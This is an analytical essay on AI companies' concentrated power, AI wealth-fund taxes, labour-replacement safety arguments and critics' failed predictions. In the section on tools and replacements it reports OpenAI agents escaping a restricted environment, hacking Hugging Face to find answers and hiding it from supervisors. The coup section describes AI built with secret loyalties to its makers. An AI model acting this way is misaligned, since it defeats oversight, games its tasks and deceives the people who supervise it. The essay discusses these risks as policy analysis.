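Altman opposed concentrated power in his April principles. When OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026, he argued again that no handful of companies or governments should control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Business Chief's *Why OpenAI thinks AI Investment Could Reshape the Economy* quotes him as saying that democratising AI can mean either that everybody gets to use it or that everybody has "a voice in where it is all going to go", and that both are important. OpenAI has done much to widen access, but ChatGPT's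 users have no vote on what the company builds next.

AI companies aren't yet more powerful than the state, at least in the United States. In 2026, federal directives forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline abruptly, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. But this isn't much comfort to anyone who wants democratic control, because a few officials made the decision and the public had no part in it.

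### If expectations collapsed

The founders' voting power at Anthropic doesn't depend on what AI can do, but the company's value does. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its current yearly revenue. Investors are paying for more than what Claude earns today, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think they are largely paying for an expected transfer of wealth from workers to shareholders as employers use AI to cut their payrolls.

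If investors lost faith in Anthropic and valued it at five times its revenue, it would be worth about $340 billion. In November it raised $117 billion by selling about 8% of the company. To raise the same amount at the lower valuation, it would have to sell about a third, and it would still owe rent on its leases. Anthropic would quickly become much weaker, even if its models were as good as before.

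The industry's overall power wouldn't shrink as much. Google and Microsoft make most of their money from other products, and the AI Now Institute argues that the largest technology companies gain from the data-centre boom even if AI disappoints. They could buy failing rivals cheaply and end up with a larger share of a smaller industry. Laws the companies had already won would also stay in force until repealed.

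Success in replacing human labour would have the opposite effect. Revenue would rise enough to justify the companies' valuations, customers would find it harder to do without AI, and workers would have less influence if they objected, because governments would no longer need their labour.

The objection to AI companies' power therefore passes the present-harm test if unaccountable power is itself a harm, as Pettit would say. It mostly passes the evidence test too, because anyone can count votes and dollars without testing a model. But much of the companies' current power comes from a forecast by investors. If today's AI had been much worse, investors probably wouldn't have made that forecast, and the companies would have much less power.

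### A tax paid in shares

The most ambitious response so far is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 and which Congress has not passed. It would tax AI companies in shares instead of money. A company with 100 shares would create 100 new ones and give them to the government, which would own half the company. Each existing owner's stake would fall by half. If the company later issued more shares, it would have to give the government enough new ones to keep its stake at 50%.

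The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would first have to split off its AI business. Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and put representatives on the boards. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. Their goals would include worker welfare and public safety, even where those conflicted with profit.

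Exactly half the votes is enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. The bill also requires companies to hand over new shares of every class, so Anthropic would apparently have to issue the government a second copy of the founders' special share. The plan would therefore challenge founders' control much more seriously than an ordinary tax would.

The payments to the public would be modest. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in the country a little over $1,000. To pay each person $30,000 a year, which might replace a low wage, the fund would need to hold about $200 trillion, more than six times the yearly output of the United States. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, they, not the government, would bear the losses.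 That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would get less. Payments from Alaska's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, fell from $3,284 per resident in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, called Sanders's plan an unconstitutional confiscation of property after he announced the idea but before he introduced the bill. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who designed the tax, reply that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The comparison helps their case, but holding half a company's shares can give the government control of the company, which holding oyster shells does not, and a court might care about that difference.

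Others think the bill covers too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell would have to pay. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that government directors would slow innovation, and R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* expects China to take the lead. Sanders would hardly deny the point about innovation, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. The warning about China is harder for him to answer, because American commissioners would have no say over Chinese companies.

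There is also an objection from the critics' own side. A government that owned half of every large AI company and paid its citizens a yearly share of the profits would have a reason to want those companies to succeed. If they succeeded by replacing workers, voters might have to choose between their neighbours' jobs and their own payments. The commissioners' duty to protect workers is meant to prevent this, but Congress could change that duty.

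### What OpenAI proposes instead

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would provide part of the money. The paper also suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A few months earlier, Anthropic had raised the idea of national funds with stakes in AI.

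These proposals would share AI companies' income without sharing control. After Sanders announced his bill, Altman told him that he agreed with some public ownership, but not with 50%. Altman and President Trump then began to discuss a voluntary arrangement. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect it to produce non-voting stakes, negotiated in private, which this president or the next could cancel. They call it a way for AI companies to bribe the government to delay regulation. They have an obvious interest in defending the compulsory version, but AI companies would keep most of the power if they could negotiate what they gave.

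A tax on automated labour would address Brynjolfsson's complaint that governments tax wages more heavily than machines. An American employer and a worker on $60,000 a year together pay about $9,200 in payroll taxes. If AI takes over the work, the government loses that money and the worker's income tax. A tax on the AI could replace some of the revenue and make the employer less eager to replace the worker.

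Deciding what to tax is difficult because the same tool can augment some members of a team and replace another. Bunn and Muresiano (2026) argue in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* that the tax code doesn't need special rules for an AI "apocalypse". The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* takes the worry about lost jobs more seriously, but finds that narrow taxes on AI probably wouldn't raise enough revenue. It favours taxing capital income more effectively in general.

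Sanders's tax and a tax on automated labour also depend on AI's capability in different ways. Sanders's tax would take half of what investors already think AI companies are worth, including the value they expect from replacing jobs that AI hasn't replaced yet. A tax on automated labour would raise nothing until AI did the work, so an employer who stopped hiring because AI might be good enough in two years would owe nothing.

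## Why replacing human labour is argued to be a safety risk

Governments funded by taxes on wages have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and in work. They would lose that reason if AI did the work and they taxed the AI instead. Some researchers think people could then permanently lose control of their governments and economies, which would make labour replacement a safety concern as well as a social one.

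There are two other arguments for a similar conclusion. One is that a leader who no longer needed human soldiers and officials could seize power with nobody in a position to refuse. The other is that an AI system that can replace a person has to be general and act on its own, which makes it hard to control. Each argument has several steps, some much weaker than others.

### Losing leverage

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose their influence over institutions little by little. In outline, the argument runs:

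1. Governments and markets serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on people's work.
2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
3. Companies and governments that don't need people have less reason to serve them.
4. Companies that profit from AI spend money on influencing laws and public opinion, so people can't easily use the state to protect themselves.
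5. People end up with too little influence to reverse any of this.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the first step with coffee. Farmers, transport workers and baristas cooperate to supply it, mostly out of self-interest, because coffee drinkers can pay. Most people can pay because they earn wages. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and according to the paper, workers' pay has been around 60% of output for over a century. If the money now paid in wages went elsewhere, much of the spending would too, and companies would make things for whoever had the money.

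People could be disempowered without anyone intending it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. That makes it harder to notice than an AI system escaping control. People might even be getting richer. If a family's income doubled while the economy grew tenfold, the family could buy twice as much, but its share of all income would have fallen by four-fifths. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and other scarce things, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

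They also sketch a model in which wages rise in the early years of automation and then collapse before AI can do everything. If the model is right, good wage figures in 2026 give little reassurance about later wages. But the model also makes the argument hard to test, because both rising and falling wages would be consistent with it.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that companies and governments will stop serving people whose work they don't need. No economy has ever run without human labour, so nobody can check this directly. The closest cases are countries that depend on income from oil and minerals.

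### The comparison with oil-rich states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organisations treat people well because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Silicon Valley companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because they needed programmers and a rival might hire them. Governments build schools partly because educated workers earn more and pay more tax.

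A government with enough oil or minerals can manage without its citizens' money. Such countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than others, a pattern economists and political scientists call the "resource curse". The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, but in 2024 almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because AI doesn't run out and oil still takes workers to extract. They also argue that jobs may not survive just because customers prefer humans. For example, most parents would want a human teacher, but a government with no use for educated workers might not pay for the school.

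Drago and Laine's examples don't all support the same conclusion. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and autocrats ruled both throughout. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. According to research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that Drago and Laine cite, Gulf rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. This fits Drago and Laine's second reason, but it means Omanis did well without being needed as workers.

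Norway did better still, with an oil fund that holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The country was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, conditions that Drago and Laine think few countries could copy. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected on the forum LessWrong that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything about resources.

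Researchers also disagree about the cross-country statistics that should help with that problem. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a study with data going back to 1800. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations summarised it as finding that extracting resources does not make democracy less likely. Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that this was true only until the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often under a stricter definition of an oil producer.

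Andersen and Ross think the change came from who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, which gave rulers an income that didn't depend on taxing anyone.

That explanation is awkward for people who want to tax AI and share out the proceeds. If it applies to AI, private companies profiting from replacing workers would do less political damage than a government living on those profits. A fund like the one Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed would pay citizens, but it would also give their government an income that didn't depend on their work.

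The oil evidence is more reassuring for established democracies. Andersen and Ross studied whether dictatorships became democratic, not whether democracies collapsed, and Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which countries that were already fairly democratic avoided political harm from finding oil. But even Norway gets only about 30% of its public revenue from oil, and it still needs people to teach, police the streets and pay income tax. AI companies hope to build something that would reduce a state's need for its people far more than oil has in any country studied, so neither Norway nor Congo is much of a guide to what would follow.

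### Soldiers and officials who refuse

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize control of the country. A special-forces unit of the KGB, the security service, was supposed to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Someone who wants to take power illegally has always needed many people to help. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this protects citizens, because soldiers and police can refuse an order, and a government has to avoid mistreating the part of the population they come from. A government that could replace its soldiers and police with AI would no longer need their consent.

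*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make a coup possible. A head of state or general could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that person. The people who build an AI system could make it secretly loyal to them, which would go unnoticed in testing and matter only once the military had adopted the system. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and planning. The third route needs very capable AI but doesn't require anyone to lose a job. The first two work only if AI has taken over jobs in which a person could have refused to take part.

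The protection could disappear well before AI has replaced everyone. Suppose an illegal order needs 100 officials, each has a one-in-five chance of refusing, and ten refusals are enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the order has a 99.8% chance of failing. If obedient AI replaces 50 of the officials, that chance falls to about 56%, and if it replaces 80, to 0.3%. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so they tend to refuse together or not at all, but the danger still grows much faster than the number of people replaced.

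The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that AI systems would be obedient. AI companies already train their models to refuse some requests, and an AI system that refused every illegal order would be a better safeguard than most officials. Human refusal often fails to stop an order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army went in under other commanders. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules against their systems helping with coups and to check those systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

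Those measures might work, but they would leave the decision to refuse with fewer people. Thousands of soldiers each decide for themselves, but every copy of an AI model has the same training, so if a leader or an engineer found a way around it, that method would probably work on all the copies. Buying from several suppliers reduces this risk, as long as the same person doesn't control them all.

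### Tools and replacements

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, objects to the kind of AI that replacing workers requires. In *Keep the Future Human* he argues that AI becomes highly risky when it combines high intelligence, generality (being able to do many kinds of task) and autonomy (acting without someone directing each step). He thinks nobody should build systems with all three traits until somebody can guarantee they are secure.

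An AI accountant would need to be good at its job, able to handle many kinds of task, and able to act on its own. It would have to read contracts, question colleagues and correct its own mistakes, and if a person had to approve each step, the employer would still need an accountant. Some AI systems have only some of these traits. A program that predicts protein shapes is extremely good at its job, but it can't do anything else and takes no action of its own. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. The early versions of ChatGPT could talk about almost anything, but they stopped after each answer.

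People find such systems hard to oversee because they can't list in advance what the system might do or check all of it afterwards. A protein program can give a wrong answer, but these systems can also take harmful actions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from their restricted environment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to their assignment. They acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and they tried to hide it.

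Aguirre would prefer companies to build AI tools that serve a purpose and stay under people's control. According to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he sees the race to automate work as one of four, alongside races for people's attention, their emotional attachment and superintelligence.

The usual reply is that customers want autonomy, so companies that sell only tools will lose. The writer Gwern Branwen made this argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The founders of Mechanize similarly argue that a better vacuum cleaner can't compete with a thousand robots.

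The reply gets stronger as AI gets faster. Suppose a person needs eight hours to write a report. If AI drafts it in one hour and a person checks it in another, the job takes two hours, half of it spent checking. If a later model drafts it in a minute, the job takes 61 minutes, nearly all of it spent checking. After that, a faster model saves the customer almost no time, and the only way to save much more is to check less. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at the company.

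This explains why market demand alone won't lead companies to adopt Aguirre's tools, but it doesn't show that governments couldn't require them. Airlines would save money by flying with one pilot instead of two, but regulators don't allow it. Aguirre calls for guardrails, legal accountability and international cooperation, partly because he doesn't expect customers to ask for less autonomous AI.

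Aguirre's argument is weakest where it assumes that only a general system can replace a worker. Self-checkouts replaced cashiers but can't do anything else, and a company might replace its accountants with ten narrow programs that are each easy to understand. Replacing workers this way could still cause a loss of leverage, but Aguirre's argument wouldn't apply. It applies to companies that want one system to do everyone's job, which is close to what OpenAI's charter describes.

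### AI that does AI research

AI companies have taken this kind of replacement furthest in their own research. Altman and Pachocki expect that within a few years, AI research done by AI will determine how fast the technology advances. The danger is that each generation of models helps build the next until the work moves faster than people can check it.

They present their automated researcher partly as a safety measure. Keeping AI under human control is a difficult research problem, and they think their staff will need AI to test ideas and find mistakes. That is plausible, but it means relying on AI to help decide whether AI is safe.

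Anthropic has published the most about how far this has gone. In June 2026, its model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September, Anthropic put the figure at over 90%. Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April, according to The Next Web. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

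These numbers don't mean that research is moving ten times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI but didn't believe it was twice as fast. The numbers are compatible with a speedup of that size. If researchers used to spend 40% of their time writing code and AI made that part instantaneous, they would finish in 60% of the time, which is about 1.7 times as fast. To go ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of their work, including deciding which experiments are worth running. METR and Epoch AI found that the models are weakest at that kind of judgment.

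Google DeepMind's account is harder to interpret. In October 2026 it reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. It said a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). Both statements could be right if progress would have slowed without AI's help. They may also differ because a careful technical report and an interview about new products have different purposes.

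The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic considers. In the first, progress stalls, which Anthropic thinks unlikely because it sees no sign of slowing. In the second, people keep control of the direction while AI does more and more of the work, so a company of 100 people could do what now takes 10,000 or 100,000. In the third, AI might improve itself without people. Anthropic places itself in the second.

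The safety argument is also most uncertain for the second path. That path becomes dangerous if those 100 people approve work they no longer understand, which depends on how much time their employer gives them. Anthropic's reviewers are slowing the company down, which means they are still doing their job. A rival that dropped its reviews would move faster, and Anthropic would then have to choose between losing its lead and reviewing less.

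### Slow adoption, votes and shares

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think much of this worry confuses inventing a technology with using it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, since owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt in the meantime, and more and more people to supervise AI for a living.

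The survey in which executives used AI for only an hour and a half a week suggests that adoption is slow. But AI companies can use a new model as soon as it works, without waiting for others to adopt it. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that accountants will vanish by 2028, but not that AI research will speed up. It also doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who fear a slow process, though it would give people who wanted to stop that process more time.

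*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection to gradual scenarios, which assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That combination may not be stable, because AI depends on chip factories, power lines and customers with money, and a country with tens of millions of angry unemployed people might not keep all of those running. The reader on LessWrong thought *The Intelligence Curse* was too calm, because it seemed to assume that AI would stop improving after it could do every job but before it became dangerous.

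Other critics accept that people could lose their leverage as workers but think they would keep it as voters. Pensioners are the best evidence for this. If leverage came only from work, pensioners would be among the worst-treated people in society, because most do no paid work. Yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and rarely dare to cut their pensions.

One reply is that working people support pensions partly because they expect to retire, and that they can threaten to strike as well as to vote. Another is that votes matter only because officials act on the result. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a country that still holds elections while AI drafts the laws, advises the politicians and enforces the decisions, so that winning an election changes little. That would take much more than people losing their jobs, so voting seems to be real protection, at least until AI also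 runs the government.

Ownership is the other possible substitute. If everyone owned a share of the machines, people could lose their wages and still have an income. But an income isn't the same as influence, and people who buy Anthropic's shares can't outvote its founders on most matters. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy owned the country's most valuable property before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, but most people today start with far less wealth. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that capital includes factories and data centres, not just money, so the people who run them would have power that small shareholders wouldn't.

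Governments could also pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would make people safer from companies but more dependent on the state. A worker with a bad employer can look for another one, but someone who lives on a government payment has no alternative. This is a better reason to make the payment a legal right that is hard to repeal than to withhold it.

### Acting before AI succeeds

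These arguments all require AI to become good at replacing people later, but not to be good at it today. If AI never got beyond its 2026 level, some people would lose their jobs, but governments would still need taxpayers and generals would still need soldiers. The safety objections therefore fail the present-harm test and depend on a forecast much more than the complaint about turbines in Southaven does.

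The companies' goal is evidence about the risk, because a harmful technology is more likely to arrive if several of the world's best-funded companies are trying to build it than if nobody is. Their goal also suggests that they would keep going after a partial success, as Scanlon's point about intentions implies. But companies have failed at well-funded goals before, and wanting to build something is weak evidence of how soon it will work.

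The argument about leverage is also a reason to act early. The Hollywood writers could shut down productions in 2023 because studios needed them. If they had waited until AI could write a good screenplay, a strike would have cost the studios very little. Similarly, a population that waited for proof that its work was no longer needed would get that proof at about the time it lost the power to respond.

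But someone could make a similar case against almost any new technology, and acting early can do harm. A government can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody could undo a permanent loss of control. Deaths caused by delaying a cure are also irreversible, which is why the founders of Mechanize want automation sooner. How long a pause is worth having depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

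Some of the companies accept part of this reasoning. OpenAI's leaders have said it would be dangerous to automate everything, and they want an international organisation that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when society needs time to catch up. They have not proposed stopping development until that organisation exists.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would stop the companies in advance. Sanders's Senate office described its purpose as preventing "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". The bill has not become law.

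*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban two kinds of AI, according to a summary by Sanders and Casar. One is any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. Developers would have to pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. The agency would monitor models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as ignoring a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements to stop other countries from building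 superintelligence.

The ban is based on the companies' stated goals. AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it would almost certainly match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so OpenAI would be breaking the law if it succeeded in building it. Congress wouldn't have to decide how soon that might happen.

Regulators would have to decide, however, whether a particular model had reached the limit. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The summary's wording makes that a serious objection, because current models already match people on a wide range of tasks in tests, and a prosecutor could argue that this is enough. A defence lawyer could reply with Epoch AI's finding that none of six leading models met its standard for employees on any task. A court would have to settle what AI can do before it could enforce the ban, even though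 a critic can support the ban without settling that.

The definition also doesn't fit the argument about leverage well. A company could replace every call-centre worker in America with specialised software that doesn't come close to meeting it. The second part of the ban covers only systems capable of planning humanity's disempowerment, but gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. The bill addresses Aguirre's worry about general, autonomous systems much better, though it would ban some highly intelligent and general systems even if they took no action on their own.

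A ban in one country might also move the work to another. The sponsors propose combining agreements with export controls, but a treaty would need inspectors who could tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Axios reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get, since the sponsors hadn't yet released the full text. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That might be easier to define, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so Congress would have to decide how much help from AI to allow.

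## The argument that critics lose ground as AI improves

Senator Sanders wants to ban superintelligence because he thinks the AI companies might build it. Cory Doctorow dislikes these companies at least as much as Sanders does, but he calls their product "just a word guessing program". In 2026 several writers, including some who also oppose the companies, argued that critics like Doctorow had based their case on AI not working, and that this case was weakening as AI improved.

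The argument combines three complaints. The first is that critics made predictions about AI that turned out to be false. The second is that they contradict themselves by saying both that AI can't do people's jobs and that it will take them. The third, which applies even to critics who made neither mistake, is that as AI becomes more useful, its benefits may come to outweigh harms that once seemed too great to accept.

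### How the quarrel began

Dan Kagan-Kans started the quarrel in February with Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, which accused the American left of hating, mocking and ignoring AI all at once. Kagan-Kans quoted four left-wing magazines that described chatbots as machines for predicting, matching or rearranging words. One of them, *The Nation*, wrote that AI knows things only as "a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5". Kagan-Kans compared this to the remark that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which is true but doesn't tell us how much the planet will warm.

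Many of these descriptions go back to the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on stochastic parrots. Bender wrote that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". As Kagan-Kans points out, "in principle" means that no improvement in the models could prove her wrong. But this also means that her claim doesn't rule out any improvement. If a model drafted flawless contracts without understanding them, junior lawyers would have reason to worry about their jobs even if Bender were right.

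Despite the broader headline, Kagan-Kans is mostly criticising magazines and academics, and thinks left-wing politicians are doing better, partly because they hear from voters who are worried about what AI can do. Bracy, whose group leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning organisations in California, says the coalition's policies already assume that AI will have profound effects on society and the economy.

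Techdirt answered a similar complaint from Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company. Shumer had told critics that the tools they mocked six months earlier were no longer the ones in use. Techdirt recommended his post for its account of how fast the models were improving, but noted that it never seriously discussed pollution, attacks on unions or the politics of the people in charge. It argued that much of the public's anger comes from those things rather than from a failure to understand the technology. That is a good answer to Shumer, but Techdirt also says that talk of AI catastrophe often misrepresents what language models can do, so its own case includes some claims about capability.

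### Failed predictions

Ed Zitron, whose newsletter reportedly has 80,000 subscribers, has had his forecasts examined more closely than any other critic's. In March 2024, he gave AI nine months to prove itself before a crash in *Have We Reached Peak AI?* By the end of that year, he was reminding readers in *Godot Isn't Making it* that he had already called the peak. Kelsey Piper's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, published in The Argument, compares his articles from 2024 with those from 2026, and *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by the programmer Dan Luu, checks many more of his claims.

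| Prediction | Who and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI has "three quarters to prove itself" | Zitron, March 2024 | No crash came. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026 |
| AI can do "not that much, and not much more in the future" | Zitron, March 2024 | METR's time horizon rose from about 50 minutes in early 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026 |
| Hallucinations "are not going away" | Zitron, March 2024 | Models still make things up, but coding agents catch many errors by running tests |
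| Generative AI "isn't getting much more efficient" | Zitron, summer 2024 | By April 2026, performance at GPT-4's level cost about a thousandth of its original price |
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" | Zitron, November 2024 | Its revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion |
| AI's pace of improvement "will stall" | The magazine *n+1*, autumn 2025 | Three stronger models came out within weeks, and a year later METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months |

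Zitron also said someone at Google should lose their job for forecasting that its Gemini assistant would have 500 million users by the end of the year, but Gemini reached 750 million. He came closer on copyright, predicting that an AI company would lose a lawsuit and the industry would face a "brutal reckoning". A judge ruled against Anthropic over its pirated library, but the settlement cost the company about eight days' revenue.

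Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the articles it linked to, and dropped claims that nobody could test or that were bound to come true, so his sample wasn't random. For example, he left out Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money, because it was nearly certain from the start. OpenAI did raise the money, and a friendlier judge might have counted the prediction, but Zitron's overall record would still have been poor.

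People had reasons to expect a slowdown in AI progress. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* describes press reports that OpenAI's successor to GPT-4 was not reliably better than the old model at some tasks, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. In August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the same doubt in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* *n+1*, responding to the same disappointing release, stated flatly that progress would stall. Newport's doubt was reasonable at the time, and much easier to justify than *n+1*'s certainty.

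How much these failures matter depends on what the critics used the predictions to prove. In 2024 Zitron argued that if AI could replace workers, plenty of ruthless firms would already be using it to replace them on a large scale. He therefore said he feared a crash in the technology industry more than automation, and expected workers to suffer most from the crash. Because his forecast failed, he has lost his reason for being calm about automation, but workers have not gained any reason to trust the companies.

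The prediction in *n+1* that AI was about to stop improving weakened the critics' case more. If that was right, nobody needed to prepare for AI that could do most office work. Kagan-Kans called the article a "stirring call to non-action", and anyone who followed it in autumn 2025 lost a year of preparation.

### What a crash would prove

In January 2026 the writer Michelle Pellon replied to Doctorow's essay *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*. She argued that he had confused whether investors are paying too much for AI companies with whether AI works. In her reading, he has good evidence that the companies need hype, but he doesn't show how it supports his conclusion that their products' abilities are mostly illusory.

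History supports her view. British investors poured money into railways in the 1840s, and hundreds of companies failed when the bubble burst in 1847, but by 1860 the country had more than 10,000 miles of working track. Amazon's shares fell by 95% in the dot-com crash, but online sales grew from 0.9% of American retail in 2000 to 15.4% in 2023. Doctorow himself cites WorldCom, a telecoms company whose fraud cost investors billions but whose fibre-optic cables are still in the ground.

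Pellon admits that people remember the bubbles that left something useful behind. Governments also spent heavily on nuclear-powered aircraft, which never flew commercially, and nobody could repeat the cold fusion results of 1989. She suggests asking whether a technology worked before the money arrived, whether early successes led to wider ones, and whether people with no financial interest could confirm the results. Her evidence on capability stops in 2024, when the best models solved fewer than half the problems in a common programming test. AI looks much more like railways than cold fusion on the evidence published since then by METR and Epoch AI.

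The inference also fails in the other direction, because a company can go bankrupt selling a product that works. According to Piper, Epoch AI found that OpenAI earned money by running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of training it before the next model replaced it. She thinks competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could easily bankrupt the loser.

For someone who objects to replacing workers, a crash would therefore solve less than it seems to. Luu points out that even if OpenAI and Anthropic were worth nothing, their models would still exist and other companies could run them. An accountant already replaced by software wouldn't get her job back if the software's maker went under.

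### "It can't do your job" and "it will take your job"

Kagan-Kans calls the critics' account of work "practically Cubist" because it has managers filling people's jobs with something that isn't real and can't do them. Critics who seem to say this are easy to find. The introduction to *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted* (Hayes) says that much AI may not work very well, and then that investors have put billions into it because it promises to eliminate jobs.

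Those two statements are consistent, because the second is about what investors hope for. Employers can also cut jobs by mistake, or choose worse work because it is cheaper, as in the cases of the hospital and the translation agency.

Suppose an employee costs $100,000 a year and produces work worth $150,000, so the employer makes $50,000. Replacing the employee with an AI system that costs $10,000 a year would be more profitable as long as the AI's work was worth more than $60,000, or 40% of what the employee produced. The employee could therefore lose the job even if critics were right that the AI couldn't do it properly. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, compare this to cheap furniture and fast fashion, which took over much of the market without ever being as good.

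If the AI's work is worth only $30,000, replacing the employee is a mistake, because the employer makes $20,000 instead of $50,000. The employer may take a year or two to notice, and the employee may have lost a home by then. But competitors who kept their staff would be doing better, so the employer would have good reason to hire again.

Critics contradict themselves if they say both that AI's work is close to worthless and that AI will permanently replace most workers. Businesses can make the mistake of buying AI that does poor work, but they can't all depend on it indefinitely. It is also inconsistent to call AI useless and warn that people will lose their influence over the state because nobody needs their work, since that would happen only if AI could do the work.

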